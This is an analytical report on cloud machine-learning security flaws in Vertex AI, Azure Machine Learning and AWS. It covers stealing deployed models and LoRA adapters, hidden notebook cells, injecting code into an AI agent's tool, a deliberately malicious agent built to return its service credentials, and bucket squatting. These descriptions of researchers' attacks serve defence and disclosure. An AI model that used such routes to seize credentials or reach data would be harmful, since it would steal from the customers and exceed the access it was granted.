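An image contains the program that serves a model, but not necessarily the model itself. The model files were in the tenant project's storage buckets, and the account could list these buckets and copy their contents. Each file's path included an ID number, which the researchers matched to an endpoint and from there to a model in the customer's own registry. This showed that the files belonged to particular models in use.

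The researchers never needed to change anything, because read-only access protects a model from tampering but not from theft. Unit 42 does not explain why the account could read so much. One plausible reason is that sharing one account across all of a customer's deployments is convenient for the platform, and that account must then be able to read every deployment's files.

### One customer's models, and only the deployed ones

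The researchers started from one deployment in Google's tenant project and gained access to all of one customer's deployed models, but not to any other customer's. The "other teams" whose models they copied were working in the researchers' own project, and the tenant project served only that project. This cross-deployment access is less serious than the cross-customer access Wiz obtained at SAP.

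Some descriptions of the flaw are broader than the test, in which the researchers copied deployed models. Unit 42 writes in places that a malicious model could steal every other model in the project, and SC Media refers to all the models stored in the environment. But a model that was only in the customer's registry would have had no copy among the deployed ones, and the prediction account's permissions applied to the tenant project.

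Unit 42 also calls the attack a "model-to-model infection", which is misleading because the poisoned model copied the others without changing them. The account's read-only permissions would have prevented any changes. Montalbano's article describes what an attacker could have done and reports no theft, although its headline about leaking enterprise models might suggest that companies had lost models.

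An attacker could in principle have combined the two flaws. The first gave write access to the customer's buckets, where the attacker could have altered a model package awaiting deployment. Once somebody deployed it, the second flaw would have exposed the other deployed models. The researchers do not describe doing this.

### Adapters and the disabled export button

Vertex AI customers could export ordinary machine-learning models from the console, Google's web interface, but the export button was greyed out for tuned large language models. Unit 42 still found those models' adapters in the tenant project's buckets, next to the ordinary models' files, and could copy them because disabling the button did not change who could read the storage.

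Unit 42 does not give the size or design of these adapters. They may be low-rank adapters, a common design that Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), but Google may have used something else.

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose that one of them, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. It takes a list of 8,192 numbers, *x*, and turns it into another list of the same length. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the matrix:

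*8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers*

With a low-rank adapter, the developers leave *W* alone and train two thin matrices beside it. The first, *A*, reduces the 8,192 numbers in *x* to a much shorter list. The length of this list is the adapter's rank, which is 16 in this example. The second matrix, *B*, expands the 16 numbers back to 8,192. The model then adds the result to what *W* produces:

*y = Wx + BAx*

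*A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain:

*(16 × 8,192) + (8,192 × 16) = 262,144 numbers*

This is one 256th of the full matrix. The adapter can change the output in only 16 independent directions, but that is often enough. *LoRA* reports that the method did as well as full fine-tuning or better on several models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it could cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000.

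An adapter's small size also makes it easy to steal. Developers typically adapt four matrices in each layer of a model, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on serving many adapters at once. If a model had 80 layers and all four matrices were the size of *W*, a rank-16 adapter would contain about 84 million numbers, or 168 megabytes at two bytes per number. The matrices it modifies would take up about 43 gigabytes.

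### What a stolen adapter is worth

Unit 42 claims that attackers with the adapters could replicate a company's custom tuning and expose sensitive information in it. Replicating the tuning also requires the base weights *W*, because the adapter supplies only the *BAx* term of the formula, which is a correction to the base model's output.

The correction is still the part the customer paid for. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect before training. Anything it later adds to the model's output comes from the customer's tuning. But the developers trained it with one particular set of base weights, and it is unlikely to work properly with any other.

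The adapter's value to a thief therefore depends on the base model. If anyone can download the base model's weights, the thief can add the adapter to them and run the company's tuned model. If only Google has the weights, the thief would need to steal those too, or make Google's service load the stolen adapter. Unit 42 reports doing neither. It does not say which model it had tuned, though the disabled export button suggests one that Google did not want to distribute.

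The adapter file had a name ending in ".txt", but its contents were not readable text, so a thief would also have to work out which numbers belong to which matrix. The researchers do not describe decoding the file or running a model with it. Their claim that the model could be replicated is therefore an untested inference.

Unit 42 says that the adapter's weights represent "highly sensitive, proprietary data", but it does not describe recovering any training data from them. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, and a thief with the complete tuned model could try to extract them by prompting it. That would be much harder with the adapter alone.

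Google stored the adapters separately, which may have limited the damage. An operator can also merge an adapter into the base weights before serving the model, an approach that *S-LoRA* attributes to the original LoRA method. If the tenant project had contained merged models, the prediction account could presumably have copied the base model along with the tuning.

The ordinary models were arguably more valuable to a thief than the adapters, which Unit 42 presents as the more alarming discovery. The researchers had both the model files and the images that served them, and a thief with both could run the models without Google. Someone who stole a bank's fraud-detection model, for instance, could privately test transactions on it until one passed.

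### What is known about the fix

Unit 42 says Google has "implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues". The researchers do not say when they reported the flaws, when Google fixed them or what Google changed, and they give no CVE number. The Hacker News, SC Media and Montalbano also report that Google fixed both flaws, but they rely on Unit 42 and quote nobody at Google. Customers could not use any of these accounts to check whether the fixes worked.

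Google's documentation provides some indirect evidence about the first flaw. In July 2026, it still listed very broad permissions for the role that Google gives to the Custom Code Service Agent.

| Resource in the customer project | What Unit 42 reported in 2024 | Google's published role in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage buckets | Create, delete, read and write | Create and delete buckets; read, write and delete files |
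| BigQuery | Access to all tables | Create tables; read, change and export their data |
| Service accounts | List accounts; request their tokens | List accounts; request their tokens; sign data on their behalf |

The role also allows the agent to export, upload and delete models, so Google's fix did not remove these permissions from the role. Google may instead have restricted access to its internal images or limited the agent's tokens. When the security company XM Cyber obtained a token for the same agent in 2026, the token's scopes were limited, but Google could have set those limits before or after ModeLeak.

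By July 2026 Google Cloud had also added a warning to the role's description that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and "effectively grants editor-level access to other services" such as storage and BigQuery. Unit 42 had reported something close to this as a vulnerability, and Google Cloud now describes it as how the platform works. The March 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* still listed much the same permissions without the warning. Google revised its documentation on Vertex AI's accounts after another Unit 42 study in 2026, and may have added the warning as part of that revision.

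Earlier documentation could mislead administrators. A Japanese version of the page from 2025, Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, says that the service agents' permissions include read-only access to all storage and BigQuery data in the project. An administrator who read this would know that a training job could read all of that data, but might not expect that it could also delete a bucket.

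Even less is known about the fix for the second flaw. Google could have narrowed the prediction account's permissions, cut its link to the clusters or given each deployment a separate account. In 2026 Unit 42 described another way to get an attacker's code into a deployed model, starting with a guessable bucket name.

### What customers could do

Customers can replace both default accounts with custom ones. For training, a custom account protects the data from the job's code, but a user can still leave the account field blank and get the Custom Code Service Agent. Administrators therefore also have to be careful about who can create jobs.

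The replacement is incomplete for a deployed model because, according to Google Cloud, the platform still uses its default account to fetch container images. Google Cloud does not say in its documentation whether code in the container could access that account.

Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in sensitive projects and checking every model before deployment. It also promotes its own AI oversight product. Its most useful advice is to keep development and production apart. If a company uses a separate customer project for each, Google creates a separate tenant project for each. A poisoned model tested in the development project would then have had no production models to copy.

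## Azure Machine Learning in 2025: how write access to storage became code execution

In July 2025, the cloud security company Orca Security reported that someone who could only read and write an Azure Machine Learning workspace's storage account could run code on the workspace's machines. In one test, that access was enough to become an Owner of the customer's whole subscription. Orca started with less access than Unit 42 had on Vertex AI, where Unit 42 began with permission to run a training job.

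Trend Micro had earlier found keys to such storage accounts in log files. Anyone with one of those keys, or with ordinary write access, would have been in much the same position as Orca's test user.

### How a pipeline fetched its code

An Azure Machine Learning pipeline is a series of steps, such as cleaning text and then training a model on it, that the platform runs in order, often on a schedule. Each step uses a component, which is a reusable piece of code. For each component, the platform creates an invoker script, a small Python program that decodes the step's settings and starts its code. At the time, the platform kept these scripts in the workspace's storage account and read them from there whenever a job ran.

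Orca built a pipeline from one of Microsoft's ready-made examples and scheduled it to run on a compute instance, the kind of managed development machine that Surana had studied. Orca then created a second user whose only permissions were read and write access to the storage account. This user could not start a job but could replace one of the scripts stored there, and the next scheduled run executed the replacement. The job's logs went to the same storage account, so the user could also read the output.

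Grzelak had described a similar gap at AWS, which checks who may attach a role to a resource but not who later changes the code that runs under that role. In Azure Machine Learning, the customer had approved the pipeline and its schedule, but the platform did not check whether someone else had since edited the script.

The test user could already read and write everything in the storage account, so a thief who wanted only the datasets and models there would not have needed to run any code. Running code gave the user access beyond the account.

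### From one secret to the whole subscription

The most immediate target was the workspace's key vault, a store for passwords and keys that Azure creates with each workspace. Orca's altered script read a test secret from the vault and printed it in the log. Orca accepts that Microsoft does not expect customers to put their own secrets there. But the workspace also uses the vault to hold keys for storage it connects to by an older, key-based method, so the vault may well contain something useful to an attacker. Orca does not describe retrieving any of those keys.

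Next, the researcher attached a managed identity to the compute instance and made that identity an administrator of a second key vault, which had no connection to Azure Machine Learning. The script read a secret from that vault too, though getting the identity's credentials inside the pipeline took some extra work. What an attacker could access this way depends on the permissions the customer has given the identity.

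Every compute instance has an owner, normally the user who created it, and code on the machine could obtain a token for that user. In the last test, the owner was the researcher's main account, which had the Owner role on the subscription. That role includes the right to assign roles to others, and the script used it to make the storage-only user an Owner as well.

The token was available because of single sign-on, a setting that lets code on a compute instance use its owner's Azure login. Orca and NetSPI both say it was on by default. According to NetSPI, turning it off would stop an attacker from getting a token for the user, but not one for the machine's managed identity.

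Before the last test, the researcher had switched the machine to a system-assigned identity, which is a managed identity that Azure creates for one particular resource, but then used the owner's token instead. Orca's summary is a little confusing because it links the Owner result to the system-assigned identity. Orca also argues that this identity would have given an attacker wide permissions, and quotes Microsoft's documentation about the powerful Contributor role. The quoted passage is about the workspace's identity, whose token Microsoft says users cannot get. A compute instance has a separate identity, and Microsoft instructs customers to give it access to storage after creating it, which suggests that it starts with few permissions or none. Orca seems to have mixed up the two identities, but this doesn't affect the Owner result.

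Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the flaw could lead to "full subscription compromise under default configurations" is only partly right. The default settings gave the code access to the machine owner's login, but that login was so powerful because the researcher was an Owner of the subscription. A data scientist's login would usually have given an attacker much less, though in a small company the person who sets up the workspace and its first machine could easily be an Owner.

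Orca also reports, based on its own data, that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning. It does not say how many of them ran scheduled pipelines on an administrator's compute instance.

### Whether storage access amounts to compute access

Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended. It treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance.

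There is a good argument that this is not a flaw in Azure. If a machine runs code from a folder, anyone who can write to that folder controls what it runs. When a company's web server automatically installs whatever its developers save to a shared code repository, those developers control the server, and few people would call that a flaw in the server. An Azure workspace's storage account is closer to such a repository than to a general file store. The customer decides who can write to it and which identities to attach to the machines. Microsoft's security documentation tells customers not to grant permission on the account to users they don't want to "access workspace computes or identities", because the account contains code that runs on those machines.

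However, according to Orca, Microsoft updated this documentation in response to its report. An administrator who assigned permissions before then might reasonably have thought that storage access only gave access to files. NetSPI also found it poorly documented that people with access only to the storage could change the code in notebooks.

Orca's main reply is that its tests went outside the boundary Microsoft had described. Even if the workspace and its storage account belong together, the second key vault was a separate resource. This example is not very strong, because the researcher, acting as the customer, had deliberately given the machine an identity with access to that vault. Microsoft's warning mentions identities, so it arguably covers the case.

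The Owner test is much harder for Microsoft to explain as the customer's choice. The pipeline code got a subscription Owner's permissions because of a default setting and because an Owner had created the machine, not because anyone had decided it should have them. An administrator could read Microsoft's warning and decide to let a contractor see everything in the workspace without expecting the contractor to be able to take over the subscription.

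In Orca's test, one person's code ran with another person's login, and Microsoft had already taken precautions against a similar risk. When an administrator creates a compute instance for a data scientist and includes a setup script, Azure turns single sign-on off, and only the data scientist can turn it on, according to Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute instance*. This is presumably because the administrator's script could otherwise run with the data scientist's login.

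### What Microsoft changed and what it promised

Although Microsoft did not accept that there was a vulnerability, it changed how jobs get their code. According to Orca, the platform now takes a snapshot of a component's code and runs jobs from the snapshot. Editing a script in storage no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. The edited script runs only if someone updates the component or registers it again.

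Orca says this "essentially fixes the vulnerability", but it still advises customers to restrict write access because future jobs or components could include altered files. It also recommends checking scripts before they run and setting storage policies that prevent changes to important ones.

Reviewing the list of users is not enough to restrict access, because someone with a leaked storage key would not need to be on it. Microsoft lists key access to the storage account as a requirement for creating compute instances, so customers who want them cannot simply turn the keys off.

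Microsoft also promised Orca that it would turn single sign-on off by default in a future version of its API, but there is no clear sign that it has done so. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's guide still described an exception in which Azure turns the setting off for a machine that an administrator has created for someone else. That exception would make little sense if the setting were already off for every new machine, so the old default probably still applied then. Microsoft's December 2025 command-line reference has no entry for single sign-on, while a July 2025 preview of the API lists the setting as an on-off value.

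A new default would not stop people from turning single sign-on back on. In August 2024 Microsoft added a command that lets users do this even if they don't have permission to make other changes to the compute instance. A customer who wants single sign-on off has to check each instance, starting with those that belong to administrators.

### Notebooks in the same account

Snapshots protect pipeline components, but the team's notebooks are in the same storage account, and NetSPI had inserted code into them there. NetSPI seems to have tested this before Orca published, since a sample notebook in NetSPI's report is timestamped August 2024.

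The file format allows the code and output of a cell, one block of a notebook, to be hidden on screen, so the owner might run the whole notebook without noticing the added code. NetSPI added a harmless cell to show that this worked.

A malicious cell could request a token for the person running the notebook, if single sign-on was enabled, and another for the machine's managed identity. According to NetSPI, an attacker could then use the person's token to collect the credentials that the workspace stores for other data sources, such as SQL databases. NetSPI describes this sequence as possible but does not report carrying out all of it.

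The Reader flaw that Microsoft fixed had given people without any storage permissions the same route. The researchers Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov had earlier reported at the Disobey conference that a user with the Reader role could obtain the credentials for a workspace's connected storage. Microsoft appeared to have stopped this by the time NetSPI looked into it, but NetSPI found that a separate request, for the workspace's default storage, also gave a Reader the key. If Microsoft's first fix was already in place, it had missed the account that held the notebooks, where write access was most useful to an attacker.

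Microsoft's decision to fix this flaw is consistent with its reply to Orca. Here Microsoft's own service had provided a key that gave far more access than the customer allowed a Reader, whereas in Orca's test the customer had granted the write access.

Orca calls the escalation it found "easy and undetected", though detection depends on what the customer records. NetSPI advises watching for requests for the storage key and for unusual changes to notebook files. The key requests appear in Azure's activity log, and customers can record the file changes by turning on diagnostic settings for the storage account. A user who already has write access may not need to request the key, and without the diagnostic settings, the edit itself may leave little trace.

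### Vulnerabilities that Microsoft recorded in 2025 and 2026

Orca gives no CVE number for its finding. Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to several other flaws in Azure Machine Learning during the same period, some with very high severity scores. Their public descriptions are so short that it is hard to tell what an attacker could have done.

| Published | Number | Type of weakness | What the attacker needed | Score out of 10 |
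|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | CVE-2025-30390 | Improper authorization | An account with few privileges | 9.9 |
| 18 July 2025 | CVE-2025-49746 | Improper authorization | An authorized account | 9.9 |
| 18 July 2025 | CVE-2025-49747 | Missing authorization | An account with few privileges | 9.9 |
| 18 July 2025 | CVE-2025-47995 | Weak authentication | An authorized account | 6.5 |
| 7 May 2026 | CVE-2026-32207 | Cross-site scripting | No account, but a user had to do something | 8.8 |
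| 12 May 2026 | CVE-2026-33833 | Injection | No account, but a user had to do something | 8.2 |
| 17 September 2026 | CVE-2026-68791 | Incorrect authorization | No account | 10.0 |

Microsoft's *Azure ML Compute Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) describes CVE-2025-30390 in one sentence, as an authorization failure that let a user gain more privileges over a network. Orca does not mention this CVE, and Microsoft considered the behaviour Orca reported to be intended, so the title alone does not show that the two are connected.

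The score of 9.9 reflects a simple attack that needed no action by a victim and could seriously affect the confidentiality and integrity of data. Microsoft also rated the flaw as affecting more than the component that contained it. On a managed platform, this could mean reaching another customer's workspace, or only getting from a computer to the same customer's storage. Microsoft does not say which, so the score is not evidence of cross-customer access.

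Three more flaws followed on 18 July under one title. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) credits a Microsoft employee, Daniel Santos, with discovering CVE-2025-49747. It says Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw, customers had nothing to do, and nobody had exploited it. For the other two, *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) from GCVE, a public vulnerability database, gives improper authorization as the cause of CVE-2025-49746, and GCVE's entry for CVE-2025-47995 gives weak authentication. Both entries list the affected product as a hosted service, so customers had no software of their own to update.

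This can lead to errors on websites that collect vulnerability reports. For CVE-2025-30390, vuln.today's *Azure Machine Learning* displays the instruction "Act Now" and lists no available patch. Microsoft's own entry lists an official fix, and only Microsoft can patch the service.

The two flaws from May 2026 involve deceiving a user. CVE-2026-32207 was a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in a victim's browser as if it came from a trusted site. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning Notebook Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026) says the company has fully mitigated the flaw and knows of no exploitation. According to vuln.today, an attacker could have used it to steal credentials and poison models. That is plausible, given what Amiga did through a SageMaker user's browser in 2021, but Microsoft does not mention either possibility. For the other flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-33833*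 (2026) lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 or later but below 1.7.6. No version fits that range, so customers could not use it to check whether they were affected.

Azure Machine Learning gave container registries, which store container images, predictable names that an attacker could exploit to disrupt a workspace, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI-25-422* (2025). The consequences were minor, with a severity score of 3.7, and Microsoft has issued a fix. The Zero Day Initiative reported the problem to Microsoft on 12 July 2024 and published the advisory on 25 June 2025.

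CVE-2026-68791 has the highest score and is the only flaw in the table that attackers could exploit without an account or a mistake by a user. vuln.today describes it as an incorrect authorization check that exposed information to attackers over the network, and reports no known exploitation. The description does not identify the information or its owner, so customers' models may or may not have been exposed.

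## Vertex AI in early 2026: the dispute over default permissions

The security company XM Cyber reported that people with few permissions in Vertex AI could take over Google's service agents. In January 2026, Google replied that the services were "working as intended", much the same answer that Microsoft had given Orca. Unit 42 published a study of one of the same service agents on 31 March, according to The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026). This time Google revised its documentation and suggested a way for customers to avoid the problem, but it kept the default permissions.

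Google automatically creates both service agents in these studies and gives each a role on the whole customer project, as Google Cloud's *Service agents* shows. Neither study reports access to another customer's data.

### An administrator's shell for a read-only user

Ray is an open-source library that runs a Python program across many machines, and developers use it for distributed training. On Vertex AI, Google runs these machines for the customer as a Ray cluster. One of them, the head node, coordinates the others.

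In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) report that a user with permission only to list Ray clusters and view their details could open a shell on the head node through a link in Google's console, and type commands there with full administrator rights. Both permissions are part of Vertex AI Viewer, a ready-made read-only role that a company might give to an auditor or to a manager following a training run.

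By default, the head node runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity that Unit 42 had obtained through a training job in ModeLeak. From the shell, a Viewer could get this agent's access token and use it to read and write storage buckets, BigQuery tables and logs in the customer project. This access would presumably have been enough to copy or replace a model, as in ModeLeak, but the researchers do not describe doing either.

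ModeLeak had left open whether an attacker could use the service agent's permission to request tokens for other service accounts. On the Ray cluster, the researchers found that such requests were blocked because the token's scopes did not cover identity management.

XM Cyber's summary table lists the result as administrator access to the Ray cluster, but the article describes only a shell on the head node. Google keeps training work off that node, but the node coordinates the other machines, so someone with full control of it could probably still interfere with them. The researchers do not report trying this.

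### Permission to update an AI agent

XM Cyber's second finding concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and calls tools to do it. Service agents, despite the name, are not AI agents. A tool is ordinary code, such as a function that converts currencies. Vertex AI's Agent Engine runs customers' AI agents on Google's machines, by default under an identity called the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

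The researchers started with permission to update an existing AI agent and added their own code to its currency tool. The next time the agent used the tool, the code ran on Google's machine and could get the service agent's token. In a real attack, an unsuspecting colleague could trigger the code by asking the agent a question. An update normally involves a staging bucket, but Vertex AI accepted a public bucket from any account, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the customer project.

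With the token, an attacker could read the project's storage buckets, users' chat sessions with its AI agents and the memories those agents had saved. XM Cyber emphasises reading, but the permissions it lists also allow changing and deleting memories, so an attacker could have altered what an agent had saved about a customer. The token gave read-only access to model files.

This attacker starts with more permissions than a Viewer has. Google expects people who build AI agents to have the Vertex AI User role, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. A developer who can change an agent's code can reasonably be allowed to do whatever that agent needs to do, but it is less obvious that the developer should be able to read every bucket in the project.

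### A malicious agent that gave away its credentials

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, whose title is almost the same as XM Cyber's, describes an attack in which the AI agent itself is malicious. The researchers built one with Google's Agent Development Kit and deployed it in a test environment. Whenever someone called the agent, a tool returned the credentials of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Unit 42 is worried about ready-made agents that developers share and others deploy without checking. As with the poisoned model in ModeLeak, the attacker would need no permissions in the customer project, but someone there would have to deploy the agent.

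The credentials gave the researchers read access to every storage bucket in the customer project. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists are all read-only, although it titled this section of its report "From Agent to Storage Admin". Its claim that an AI agent could compromise "an entire GCP environment" (GCP is Google Cloud) also goes well beyond what it tested.

The researchers could also reach some of Google's own material. They found the name of a restricted repository of container images in the deployment logs, and used the service agent's credentials to download images that Unit 42 describes as the core of the service that runs AI agents. They could also list other restricted images there that they had not known about. An ordinary user account could not open the repositories.

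In the tenant project's storage, Unit 42's researchers found files that Google had used to deploy their agent, including a pickle file with the agent's code. It also contained some of Google's internal source code. Unit 42 did not test whether an attacker could run code by altering the pickle file, and does not claim that it could change the file.

### Where the access stopped

One of the deployment files named an internal Google bucket. The researchers tried to open it but couldn't, because the service agent had no permission to read it.

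The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. The scopes alone gave no access, because by default the service agent has no permission to open anyone's mail or files. XM Cyber had found the reverse on the Ray cluster, where the service agent had permission to manage identities but its token lacked the required scope.

However, customers could not narrow the Workspace scopes. If an administrator later gave the service agent access to the company's Drive files so that an AI agent could search them, the scopes would not stop a thief from using the same access.

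Changing Google's production images would have been far more serious, because an altered image might have run in other customers' AI agents. Unit 42 asked Google's security team about this, and Google said it had strong controls to prevent the service agent from altering the images. Unit 42 calls this a "validation", but it describes no attempt to change an image, so the evidence for these controls is Google's own statement.

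### Google's two replies

XM Cyber does not report why Google replied that the behavior was "working as intended". The reply was not quite final, because Google forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Four days after XM Cyber published its findings, *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described them as a "high-severity" vulnerability.

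Google responded more fully to Unit 42. It revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and service agents, and it advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. Google also changed how the Agent Development Kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's sample code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not say that Google meant this as a fix. The change may be the option to deploy an agent directly from source files, which needs no staging bucket but leaves the agent running under the same identity.

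Although the two replies look different, in both cases the default permissions stayed and customers had to protect themselves. Google treated another report from the same winter differently. The security company Tenable (2026) had found a way to steal a user's access token through Workbench, Vertex AI's managed notebooks, if the user clicked a button. Google accepted the bug within ten days, paid Tenable a reward and removed the faulty start-up script from new Workbench images. Google seems to distinguish between software that leaks a token by mistake and code that gets a token because the platform is designed to provide one.

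### Whether documentation settles the matter

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions it needs. A currency converter does not need to read every bucket in a project, so the default breaches this principle even if Google documents it clearly.

It is harder to say whether the default also allows privilege escalation, because that depends, as in Alice's case, on what the administrator meant to grant. By July 2026, Google Cloud stated that permission to create an AI agent "implies read access" to the stored files in the customer project. An administrator who reads this and still grants the permission has arguably granted the read access too. Google Cloud also tells customers that users share control of the resources they can access, so if one person registers a model, other authorized users in the project can change or delete it. On this view,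 the customer project is the security boundary, and a company that wants to keep two teams apart should give each its own project.

But Google's warnings do not cover the permissions XM Cyber started with. The warning about AI agents covers creating them but not updating them. The warning about the Custom Code Service Agent covers creating training jobs, which XM Cyber's Viewer did not need permission to do. An administrator could restrict both permissions and still have the problems XM Cyber reported. The table of service agents on the same page omits the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, although its role appears in the much longer list of roles.

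The Viewer finding is especially hard to defend as intended behaviour, because few administrators would expect a read-only role to let someone change the company's data tables. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says people need at least the platform's User role to connect to a cluster through its public endpoint, which suggests Google did not want Viewers to control clusters. The guide does not say who can open the shell, so it is unclear whether Viewers still can.

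It is also unclear which revision Unit 42 prompted. In an older Chinese version of its page, Google Cloud already explained that jobs and models act under their own identities and mentioned the read access to storage and BigQuery, which the Japanese version from 2025 also mentions. If Unit 42 prompted those additions, Google probably made them before either study appeared. Google added the warning about training jobs later and may have added the one about AI agents at the same time.

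### What a narrow default would break

The best practical argument for broad default permissions is that defaults have to work for customers who have not configured anything. If the Custom Code Service Agent had no access to storage, a new customer's first training job would probably fail until an administrator worked out which account needed access to which bucket. Existing jobs that depend on the default would fail too.

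Some customers already struggle with missing permissions. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user could not get an AI agent to call another Google service and did not know which account the agent was running under. Someone suggested granting the missing permission to the default service agent. This would probably solve the problem, but it would also give the permission to every other AI agent that uses the default, because they all share that account. If the default were very narrow, many customers could do the same, and some would probably grant more than Google does now.

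This argument is much weaker for AI agents than for training jobs. Google now offers agents an alternative identity that starts without access to the customer's buckets. Google says the identity's default roles give an agent the basic permissions it needs to operate. If an agent needs files, the customer could give it access to particular buckets.

Google could also narrow the default for new projects only, much as it exempted some existing organisations when it extended the actAs check. Removing Viewers' access to the shell would be even easier. Some people might lose a convenient way to investigate problems, but training jobs do not need Viewers to have administrator rights.

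### Replacing the default identity

To follow Google's advice to Unit 42, a customer creates a service account, gives it the permissions that the AI agent needs and specifies it when deploying the agent. This was apparently not always possible. A reply in *Credential error during agent builder deployment*, another thread on Google's forum, says that customers could not yet choose a different account for these deployments.

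Code in the AI agent can still get a token for the custom account, so the benefit depends on how few permissions the account has. Google says the account will probably need the Vertex AI User role, which Google also recommends for people who build agents. Someone who steals the token might therefore still be able to do a lot within Vertex AI, but could not read the company's buckets unless the customer had allowed it.

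According to Google's guide, the person who deploys an agent with a custom account needs permission to use that account. The guide does not specify whether someone who later updates the agent's code needs it too. If they don't, XM Cyber's second finding would also apply to custom accounts, much as Grzelak showed for execution roles on SageMaker.

Google now recommends the newer alternative, agent identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes how it works on Agent Runtime, the new name for the service that runs AI agents.

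| | Default service agent | Custom service account | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | All AI agents left on the default | Any AI agents the customer assigns to it | One AI agent |
| Access to the customer's buckets at first | Read all of them | None until the customer grants it | None until the customer grants it |
| Use of a stolen token elsewhere | Possible | Usually possible | Blocked unless the customer turns the protection off |
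| What the customer has to do | Nothing | Create the account, grant roles and name it at deployment | Choose it when creating the AI agent |

Blocking tokens outside the service would prevent the kind of theft that Unit 42 demonstrated, in which the AI agent handed its token to the caller. Malicious code could still use the identity from inside the agent, so the narrow starting permissions are probably the more important protection. Google Cloud also says that other accounts cannot impersonate an agent identity and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for it.

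Customers still have to ask for an agent identity. Google's instructions only cover choosing it for a new AI agent, so customers presumably have to recreate older ones. The default role also remains broad. In July 2026 it still allowed reading every bucket, and it also allowed creating and deleting model endpoints and getting read tokens for linked source-code repositories. XM Cyber did not list these last permissions in January, though its list may have been incomplete.

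Agent identity does not help with Ray clusters, which are not on Google's list of services that support it. Customers can instead set a custom service account for all the machines in a cluster, according to Google Cloud. In the console this is an optional setting under "Advanced options", and customers who skip it get the Custom Code Service Agent.

Google also does not automatically upgrade existing clusters, because that could interrupt training, so an improvement to new clusters might not protect one that has been running for months. It advises customers to delete and recreate clusters at least every 30 days. XM Cyber recommends removing the two Ray permissions from people who do not need to use the machines. Both permissions are part of the ready-made Viewer role, so a company that follows this advice has to write its own narrower role.

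## Guessable storage names: SageMaker in 2024, Vertex AI in 2026

In bucket squatting, an outsider registers a storage name before the victim's software does. The attacker needs no role in the victim's project, whereas the attacks XM Cyber described required at least a read-only role. AWS fixed a flaw of this kind in SageMaker in 2024, and Google fixed two in Vertex AI in 2026. Both companies treated these flaws as vulnerabilities, unlike the broad default permissions.

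### Why a taken name can be dangerous

Amazon's storage service, S3, normally doesn't let two customers use the same bucket name. The rule applies across a whole partition, a large group of regions, according to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*. Google Cloud has a similar rule. A program can therefore find a bucket by its name without knowing who owns it.

This becomes a problem when software generates the bucket name. To store a customer's files, a platform might create a bucket whose name combines a fixed prefix with the customer's account number and the region. Each customer gets a different name, but anyone who knows the account number can work it out. If an outsider creates the bucket first, the customer's software finds that a bucket with that name already exists.

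Software often checks whether a bucket exists, creates it if it doesn't, and otherwise starts using it. This check gives the same result for the customer's own bucket and for a stranger's. An ownership check tells them apart by comparing the account that owns the bucket with the account that should own it. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* explains how a program can do this on S3 by including the expected owner's account number in its request.

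| Who has the name | Software that checks only existence | Software that also checks ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Creates the bucket | Creates the bucket |
| The customer | Uses it | Uses it |
| A stranger, who keeps the bucket closed | Fails with an error | Refuses the bucket |
| A stranger, who opens the bucket to others | Delivers the customer's files to the stranger | Refuses the bucket |

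Cloud storage services don't require a bucket to belong to the account using it, because customers often have good reasons to use someone else's bucket, such as one holding a dataset that a partner company shares. The software that generated the bucket name is better placed to check ownership, since that bucket should belong to the customer.

### Guessable names in six AWS services

Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes flaws of this kind that the company reported in six AWS services in February 2024. The research began with CloudFormation, which sets up cloud resources from a template file. When a customer first uploaded a template through the web console in a new region, AWS created a bucket to hold it, which many customers probably never noticed.

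The bucket's name included 12 random letters and digits, which allow 36¹², or about 4.7 billion billion, combinations, too many to guess. But AWS used the same 12 characters for a customer in every region, so anyone who saw one bucket's name could work out the others. Aqua Security found many such names in public code on GitHub. An attacker could claim the name in a region the victim had not used yet, wait for a template to arrive and add an administrator role to it. The role would be created only if the person deploying the template had permission to create one.

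Service Catalog, which distributes approved templates within a company, used the same kind of name. The other four services (Glue, EMR, SageMaker and CodeStar) used the account number instead of random characters. AWS does not consider account numbers secret, but Aqua argues that customers should keep them secret. A search of GitHub returned about 157,000 results containing them.

The damage depended on what each service put in its bucket. Glue, which prepares data for analysis, stored scripts there, so an attacker could change them and run code with the Glue job's permissions. In CodeStar, an attacker could stop the victim from creating a project, but nothing leaked.

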